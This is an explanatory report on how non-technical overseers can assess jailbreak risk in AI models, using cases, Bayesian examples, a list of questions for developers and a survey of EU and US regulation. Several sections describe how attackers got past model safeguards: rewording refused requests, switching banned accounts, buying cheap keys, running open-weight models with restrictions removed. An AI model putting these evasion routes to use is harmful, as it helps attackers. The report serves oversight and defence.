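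Trim was also building a reputation and then advertising a product, so he had reason to exaggerate. Another forum member confirmed his methods, but Maor doesn't describe any test of the tool. Maor seems to overstate the importance of Trim's claim that he used a modified system prompt leaked from Fable 5, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and relies on training and classifiers to block cyberattacks. The tool also ran on Opus 4.8, which has weaker safeguards than Fable 5.

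Banning Trim might not have achieved much, since he told readers where to buy a black-market key for Claude for $4. When an attacker can replace a banned account so cheaply, the developer has to block the jailbreak technique.

Trend Micro, another outside firm, found a similar case. The firm's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini from September 2025 to write propaganda, steal credentials and run a cryptocurrency scam.

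### Boko Haram's use of AI

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They told her that both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for tasks including planning attacks and designing explosives.

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign jihadists trained one faction's commanders between 2023 and 2025, including in how to jailbreak models. Both factions set up special units that ran accounts on several services. When a service refused a request, the units tried to work around the refusal or asked their trainers for help. When a service blocked an account, they moved to another.

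ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates the study's publication to July 10, 2026, about three years after the earliest training. Some developers evidently detected something, since they blocked accounts, but the group treated the blocks as a manageable nuisance. It also spread its questions over several companies, so each could see only part of its activity. Developers would have a better chance of recognising such a group if they shared information about the accounts they ban.

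The study can't show how long any developer took to notice an account, because former members wouldn't know. It also doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether its methods work against the latest safeguards. Some of the group's questions were general ones that safeguards are not meant to block. News reports also give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026.

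Long-running misuse is more likely to become public than attempts that a developer stopped on the first day, so these cases can't show how often detection fails. A broader study is more favourable to developers. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* reports that researchers analysed 97,895 threads from underground forums and found that most jailbreak techniques stopped working after a short time. Developers can read many of these forums, though, so jailbreaks that criminals keep to themselves may last longer.

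### Published response times

Developers publish more about how they repair jailbreaks than about how long the repairs take. In 2025, Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks revealing a fundamental weakness might need weeks or months. These are general ranges, so they don't show how long a typical repair took or how many took longer. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier less than three weeks after Amazon's finding, but that period also included negotiations with the government.

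OpenAI describes its steps for assessing and repairing jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent but gives no times for them. It says that AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and that OpenAI had repaired all seven. OpenAI planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing, so outsiders had not yet confirmed all the repairs when it announced them.

Less is known about how long misuse goes undetected. Anthropic (2025) said it banned the accounts behind one criminal operation "as soon as we discovered this operation", which could have been a day or a year after the operation began. The case in which attackers used a stolen key for three weeks is more informative because it shows how long the misuse lasted.

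Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is good news if its monitoring works well, but a developer with poor monitoring could truthfully report the same thing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that policymakers and the public can't see how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, and that developers set their own repair timelines. After each incident, a developer could estimate how long detection took by searching its records for the first use of the jailbreak. It could also have staff use a known jailbreak from ordinary-looking accounts and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice. Anthropic planned a similar test in 2025, saying it would run its monitoring on bug bounty traffic to see how well the monitoring identified people who got past the safeguards. Publishing the typical and longest detection times would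 reveal little about how any jailbreak works.

### Why released weights can't be repaired

When a developer adds a new classifier to a hosted model, it applies to everyone's next request, and users can't opt out. If the developer has published the weights, it can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason not to. The developer also can't see what people do with private copies, so it may never learn of a jailbreak used on them. Companies that host the model can add their own filters and monitoring, but an attacker can avoid those by running a private copy, so the exposure period has no end.

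In his first post, Trim suggested renting a server for $3 an hour and running a copy of GLM-5 with its restrictions removed if Claude and several other models refused. Repairing Claude would still have been worthwhile if GLM-5 was worse at finding weaknesses, but it could not have stopped him from using AI. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't count on later repairs, so it has to judge the release by what people could do with the model with every safeguard removed.

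## How an overseer without technical training can decide

Overseers often have to choose between experts who disagree. In June 2026, White House officials said the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was dangerous, and Anthropic said it was minor. Very few outsiders could check either claim. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked when a layperson in this position can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

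Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only an expert can check, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check too. A minister can't check whether a classifier recognises disguised requests, but can check whether the testers attacked the version now on sale if given the two version numbers to compare. An overseer can learn a lot by asking for exoteric evidence.

### Judging the experts

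Goldman suggests watching how experts answer each other. An expert who rebuts every objection, while her opponent leaves several unanswered, probably knows more, even if the listener can't follow the rebuttals. In the Fable 5 dispute, a layperson could see that the official who called weaker models less capable than Mythos had not answered Anthropic's point about what the jailbreak obtained. Overseers can find unanswered objections by sending each side's main objection to the other and asking for a written reply.

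This method fails when one side can't or won't speak freely. A government tester may have classified evidence, a hacker may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a rival developer may keep quiet because its own models have jailbreaks too. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. That would favor developers, who can afford better spokespeople than hackers can.

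Counting how many experts agree is riskier than it looks. Suppose experts X and Y both say that a model's safeguards are adequate. By Bayes' rule, their combined opinion multiplies the odds that this is true by

[P(X approves | adequate) / P(X approves | inadequate)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, adequate) / P(Y approves | X approves, inadequate)]

If reviewer Y would agree with reviewer X whether or not the safeguards were adequate, Y's opinion adds no evidence. For example, an overseer may start out 50 per cent confident that the safeguards are adequate, knowing that X approves 80 per cent of adequate safeguards and 40 per cent of inadequate ones. X's approval raises the overseer's confidence to 67 per cent. If Y is equally accurate and ran separate tests, Y's approval raises it to 80 per cent. If Y merely trusted X's report, it stays at 67 per cent, no matter how many other reviewers did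 the same.

Dozens of people signed the open letter about Fable 5, but according to Katie Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures counted for much less than dozens of separate tests would have. A rival or hacker who repeats a claim on social media also adds little evidence for it, while separate attacks on a model by two government institutes add a lot.

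Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. One reason to agree is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If fifty experienced testers all trust the same colleague, that is some evidence that she is reliable. Overseers should ask each supporter what they read or tested before deciding how much their agreement counts.

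Credentials are a form of agreement among experts, since other experts award them. They are most useful for judging government testers, whose institutes have long records of evaluations, and least useful for judging hackers, since even a gifted hacker may have no credentials. Engineers at the developer and its rivals may have excellent credentials, but their employers choose who speaks. A credential also has to match the question. A biologist can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, but may not know how reliably a jailbreak obtains such answers.

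American judges have a related problem when they decide which expert testimony to admit. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993 the governing test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. In 1993 the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several criteria. Testers still define "universal jailbreak" differently and have no agreed scale of severity, so a judge who insisted on general acceptance might have to exclude most of the evidence about jailbreaks.

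A layperson can more easily find out whether a source has an interest in the conclusion. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs. Still, a favourable report that the seller paid for is weak evidence, because readers would have expected one anyway. An unfavourable report from a seller, such as Anthropic's study of what jailbroken models can still do, is much stronger evidence.

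Nearly everyone in a dispute about jailbreaks has a stake in the outcome. Developers want to sell their models, hackers want recognition, and testing firms want contracts or attention. A rival may gain from a competitor's trouble, but it may also have invested in that competitor, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Governments can have their own quarrels with a developer. When both sides have something to gain, overseers should give more weight to admissions that hurt the speaker and to results that anyone can reproduce.

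Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check later what only experts could judge at first. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. Anthropic warned at launch that Fable 5 had narrow jailbreaks, and this proved right within two days. Moussouris's predictions about the repair were only half right.

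Nobody can build a track record by claiming that a model has no universal jailbreak, since a single discovery can refute the claim but nothing can confirm it. Testing can settle a prediction such as "your testers will need more than 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak". Overseers should collect such predictions in writing from developers, rivals and government testers, and check them later. A hacker's record of jailbreaks that other people have reproduced is good evidence of skill at finding them, but not of judgment about how much harm they could do.

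*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that methods like Goldman's reliably leave a layperson with a better-justified belief. That is a serious worry for a newspaper reader, and Goldman points out that a juror can't investigate the witnesses' track records. Unlike jurors, many overseers, such as regulators, boards and large customers, can demand documents, pay for a test or postpone the decision.

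### Questions to put to a developer

An overseer should ask the questions below in order. If outside tests show that the model gives attackers little help even without safeguards, the overseer can stop after the first question.

| Question | Answer that should reassure | Answer that should not | Document to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What could attackers do if every safeguard failed? | Outside testers measured it and found little beyond what other tools offer | "Our safeguards prevent misuse" | Outside test report on the model with safeguards off |
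| 2. Whom should the safeguards stop, from doing what, and for how long? | A named harm, a type of attacker and a number of hours | "We take misuse very seriously" | Safety case, dated before the tests |
| 3. Did testers attack the version on sale? | Yes, or a full list of the differences | "They attacked a very similar model" | Version numbers in the test report, and a log of later changes |
| 4. Who attacked it, with what access, and what did they obtain? | Several outside teams, with their hours and partial successes | "Thousands of hours and no universal jailbreak" | The testers' own reports |
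| 5. For whom are safeguards weaker or switched off? | A short list, with a reason and an end date for each exemption | "Nobody", with no record of a check | Log of settings, checked by an outsider |
| 6. How long did you take to notice jailbreaks in use? | Measured times, including a drill with a known jailbreak | "We have seen no misuse" | Incident log and the results of the drill |
| 7. Who checked the last repair? | An outsider, using reworded versions of the jailbreak | "We have resolved it" | Retest report, with false alarms before and after |
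| 8. What would make you restrict the model, and who decides? | A written trigger, a deadline and a named person | "It would depend on the circumstances" | Plan approved by the board, and the record of a rehearsal |

If the answer to the first question is that the model could do great harm, the overseer should demand better evidence on all the others.

An overseer can also find problems by comparing the documents. If the change log shows that the developer replaced a classifier in May and the outside test report dates from March, nobody outside has tested the current safeguards. An overseer can notice this by comparing the two dates, without knowing how classifiers work.

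Developers may reasonably black out prompts and technical details, but not dates, hours or the number of successes. Testers should be free to speak to the overseer without the developer present, which may require the developer to waive a confidentiality agreement. The overseer can then ask what the tester found that the developer's summary leaves out.

A young company may lack a document because it has never run a drill, so a missing document isn't proof of danger. The overseer can ask the company to run a drill and see how long it takes to agree.

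### Two invented dossiers

Suppose an overseer has to compare two models that would be equally dangerous without safeguards:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known universal jailbreaks | None | Two, both repaired |
| Outside testing | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time to notice a jailbreak in use | 60 days, when somebody publishes it, because there is no monitoring | 4 days |
| Time to repair it | 10 days | 4 days |

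Nobody has broken Model A, but it may not be the safer model. Suppose safeguards are either weak or strong. Experts find, on average, one universal jailbreak per 50 hours of work against weak safeguards and one per 1,000 hours against strong ones. Before seeing any test results, the overseer thinks each model is equally likely to have weak or strong safeguards.

Finding two jailbreaks in 2,000 hours is much better evidence of strong safeguards than finding none in 40. Testers would have a 45 per cent chance of finding no jailbreaks in 40 hours if A's safeguards were weak (e^(−40/50)), and a 96 per cent chance if they were strong (e^(−40/1,000)). Finding none therefore lowers the chance that A's safeguards are weak only from 50 to 32 per cent. If B's safeguards were weak, testers would have found about 40 jailbreaks in 2,000 hours. They found two, about as many as expected from strong safeguards,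 so B's are almost certainly strong.

Suppose equally skilled attackers spend 100 hours a year on each model. They would find an average of 2 jailbreaks a year in a model with weak safeguards and 0.1 in a model with strong ones. For A, this gives 0.32 × 2 + 0.68 × 0.1, or about 0.7 a year, and each would work for 70 days. For B, it gives 0.1 a year, and each would work for 8 days. Attackers would have a working jailbreak for about 49 days a year with A and less than one day with B.

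The result depends on the dossiers being accurate:

| Changed assumption | A, days exposed a year | B, days exposed a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0.8 |
| A's safeguards are strong after all | 7 | 0.8 |
| B's testers attacked an old version, and the results don't carry over | 49 | 8 |
| A third of B's jailbreaks escape its monitoring for a year | 49 | 13 |
| A reworded version of one of B's old jailbreaks works all year | 49 | 365 |

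B remains better protected under most of these changes, even if its test results are worthless, because its developer notices and repairs jailbreaks quickly. The most dangerous possibility is that the developer blocked only the original wording, in which case attackers might never have lost access. An overseer should therefore have somebody try reworded versions of the two old jailbreaks before relying on anything else in B's dossier.

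The fourth row matters because B's four-day figure can include only the jailbreaks its developer noticed. If B's monitoring misses a third of jailbreaks and A's safeguards turn out to be strong, A is the better protected model, with 7 days of exposure compared with 13 for B. The comparison would also change if B were much more capable than A. Under the original figures, the two models would be equally harmful if a day of access to B did about 60 times as much harm as a day of access to A, which is possible if B can break into company networks and A can't.

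A's developer could greatly improve its case with another 115 hours of outside testing, about three weeks' work for one expert. If it found no jailbreak, the chance that A's safeguards are weak would fall from 32 to 5 per cent. Attackers would still have a working jailbreak for about 14 days a year on average without monitoring, but monitoring and repairs as fast as B's would reduce that to under two days.

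### Choosing a response

An overseer who isn't satisfied can do more than leave a model alone or ban it. Each response suits different evidence and has its own cost if the overseer has misjudged the danger:

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the danger is small | Cost if the danger is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more tests | Nobody has measured the danger, and there is no sign of attackers using a jailbreak | Testers' time and some delay | Attackers can use the model while testers work |
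| Narrow access | The model's abilities are dangerous, but some users badly need them | Small firms and defenders who can't qualify lose the model | Attackers may steal or borrow approved accounts |
| Require a repair by a date | Testers have reproduced the jailbreak, and the developer can watch for its use | More harmless requests blocked | An attack before the deadline, or a repair that blocks only one wording |
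| Suspend | The jailbreak gives serious help, and nothing milder would stop attackers in time | All users lose the model, including defenders | Little, unless attackers can switch to another model |

Asking for tests is usually the best first step because it takes little effort and improves later decisions. It is a poor choice if attackers already have a dangerous jailbreak, because they could complete an attack before the tests are finished.

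A rough calculation can help with suspension. Let *p* be the chance that a jailbreak gives attackers serious help, *L* the expected weekly loss if it does, *s* the share of that loss that suspension would prevent, and *C* the weekly cost of suspension to legitimate users. Suspension is worthwhile for the coming week if

p × s × L > C

If serious help would mean a 10 per cent chance each week of a $2 billion attack, *L* is $200 million a week. If suspension costs users $20 million a week and would prevent 80 per cent of the loss, the overseer should suspend when *p* is above 12.5 per cent. If suspension would prevent only 10 per cent of the loss because attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, it would only break even, even if the overseer were certain about the jailbreak. This is why the comparison with weaker models mattered so much in the Fable 5 dispute.

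The overseer should redo the calculation each week, because tests may lower *p* and the burden on users may grow as they run out of alternatives. The formula is less helpful for a pandemic, where *L* can be so large that almost any *p* would justify suspension. An overseer who reasons that way about every remote possibility will suspend every capable model. The overseer should instead require evidence that the jailbreak works on dangerous requests, and accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater.

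An order restricting a model should specify what the developer has to fix, which test would end the restriction and when the order expires. Otherwise the developer's engineers have to guess, as Anthropic's did in June, and a temporary measure can last indefinitely. Overseers should also avoid punishing disclosure. If a developer reports a jailbreak and immediately has to withdraw its product, other developers will look less hard for jailbreaks or report fewer of them.

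For the two invented models, a sensible overseer would leave B on sale while an outsider rechecks its repairs. The overseer would give A's developer a deadline for more outside testing and for introducing monitoring, and would also narrow access to A until then if its abilities were especially dangerous. Suspending B because of its two jailbreaks while leaving A alone would withdraw the model with better evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

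Some overseers have fewer options. A hospital can't order a repair, but it can stop using a model or include the eight questions in its next contract. A judge usually has to consider what the developer knew at the time, so the dates on the developer's documents matter more than its current answers.

### Who can do the technical work

Most overseers will need somebody else to test the model or inspect the developer's records. Several laws and one voluntary agreement could help, but they differ in whether they require any evidence about jailbreaks:

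| Source of evidence | Status in December 2026 | Does it require evidence about jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must carry out and document adversarial testing |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, only a published framework and summaries of risk assessments |
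| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No, it is similar to California's law |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Not directly, though auditors can check whether promised tests took place |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due to be hired by December 31, 2026 | Not explicitly, though auditors must assess whether controls work |

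The EU's powers are the strongest. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules about assessing and disclosing risks. That grouping is fair, but neither state law gives a regulator comparable powers to test a model. The AI Act doesn't set a minimum number of hours for adversarial testing (red-teaming), so a regulator still has to judge whether a developer did enough.

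California and New York rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so outsiders can see whether it has broken its own commitments. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws each cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state, which includes practically every major developer.

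Illinois adds annual audits for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors will examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act, and must have expertise in the safety of advanced AI. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the audit's result. The developer still hires the auditor, so these rules remove only the most obvious conflicts of interest.

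The audit mainly checks whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. An auditor could conclude that it did without anyone attacking the model. However, the bill passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires each framework to cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release and how it uses third parties to assess whether they work. An auditor can therefore compare a developer's promises about outside testing with its records, though a developer that promises little will pass this part of the audit easily.

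The Illinois law's reporting rules are less helpful for jailbreaks. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, or 24 in the most urgent cases. The definition covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or from losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A universal jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone gets hurt doesn't appear to fit any of these categories, so customers who want to be told about one will have to require it in their contracts.

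Overseers outside the state government will see only part of what the auditors find. Developers must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the Act exempts some related information from freedom-of-information requests. It also says the Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so enforcement is up to the state's Attorney General. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

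Buyers can use another part of the law sooner. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from January 2027, developers releasing a model must summarise their risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. A hospital could check this summary for answers to questions 3 and 4 before contacting the developer, though it may leave out the hours and the partial successes.

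The White House Accord could produce outside assessments sooner than Illinois will. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports.

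The companies have agreed to hire the outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about boards is also weak, because each company promises only that it "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

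Under the wording quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Such an auditor should notice if a developer has switched a classifier off, as Anthropic did for its contractors. But a classifier can operate as intended and still miss a disguised request. An auditor who inspects only settings and logs would never discover this, though one who attacks the product might. The Accord allows either approach, so overseers should ask to see the auditor's contract and check whether it covers attacking the model on sale and publishing the results.

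An overseer who can't wait for any of these can commission a test. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 115 extra hours of testing that would greatly strengthen model A's case would cost $34,500, or $1,725 each if twenty hospitals split the cost. Their contracts would have to allow the testing, which some developers' terms of service may forbid.
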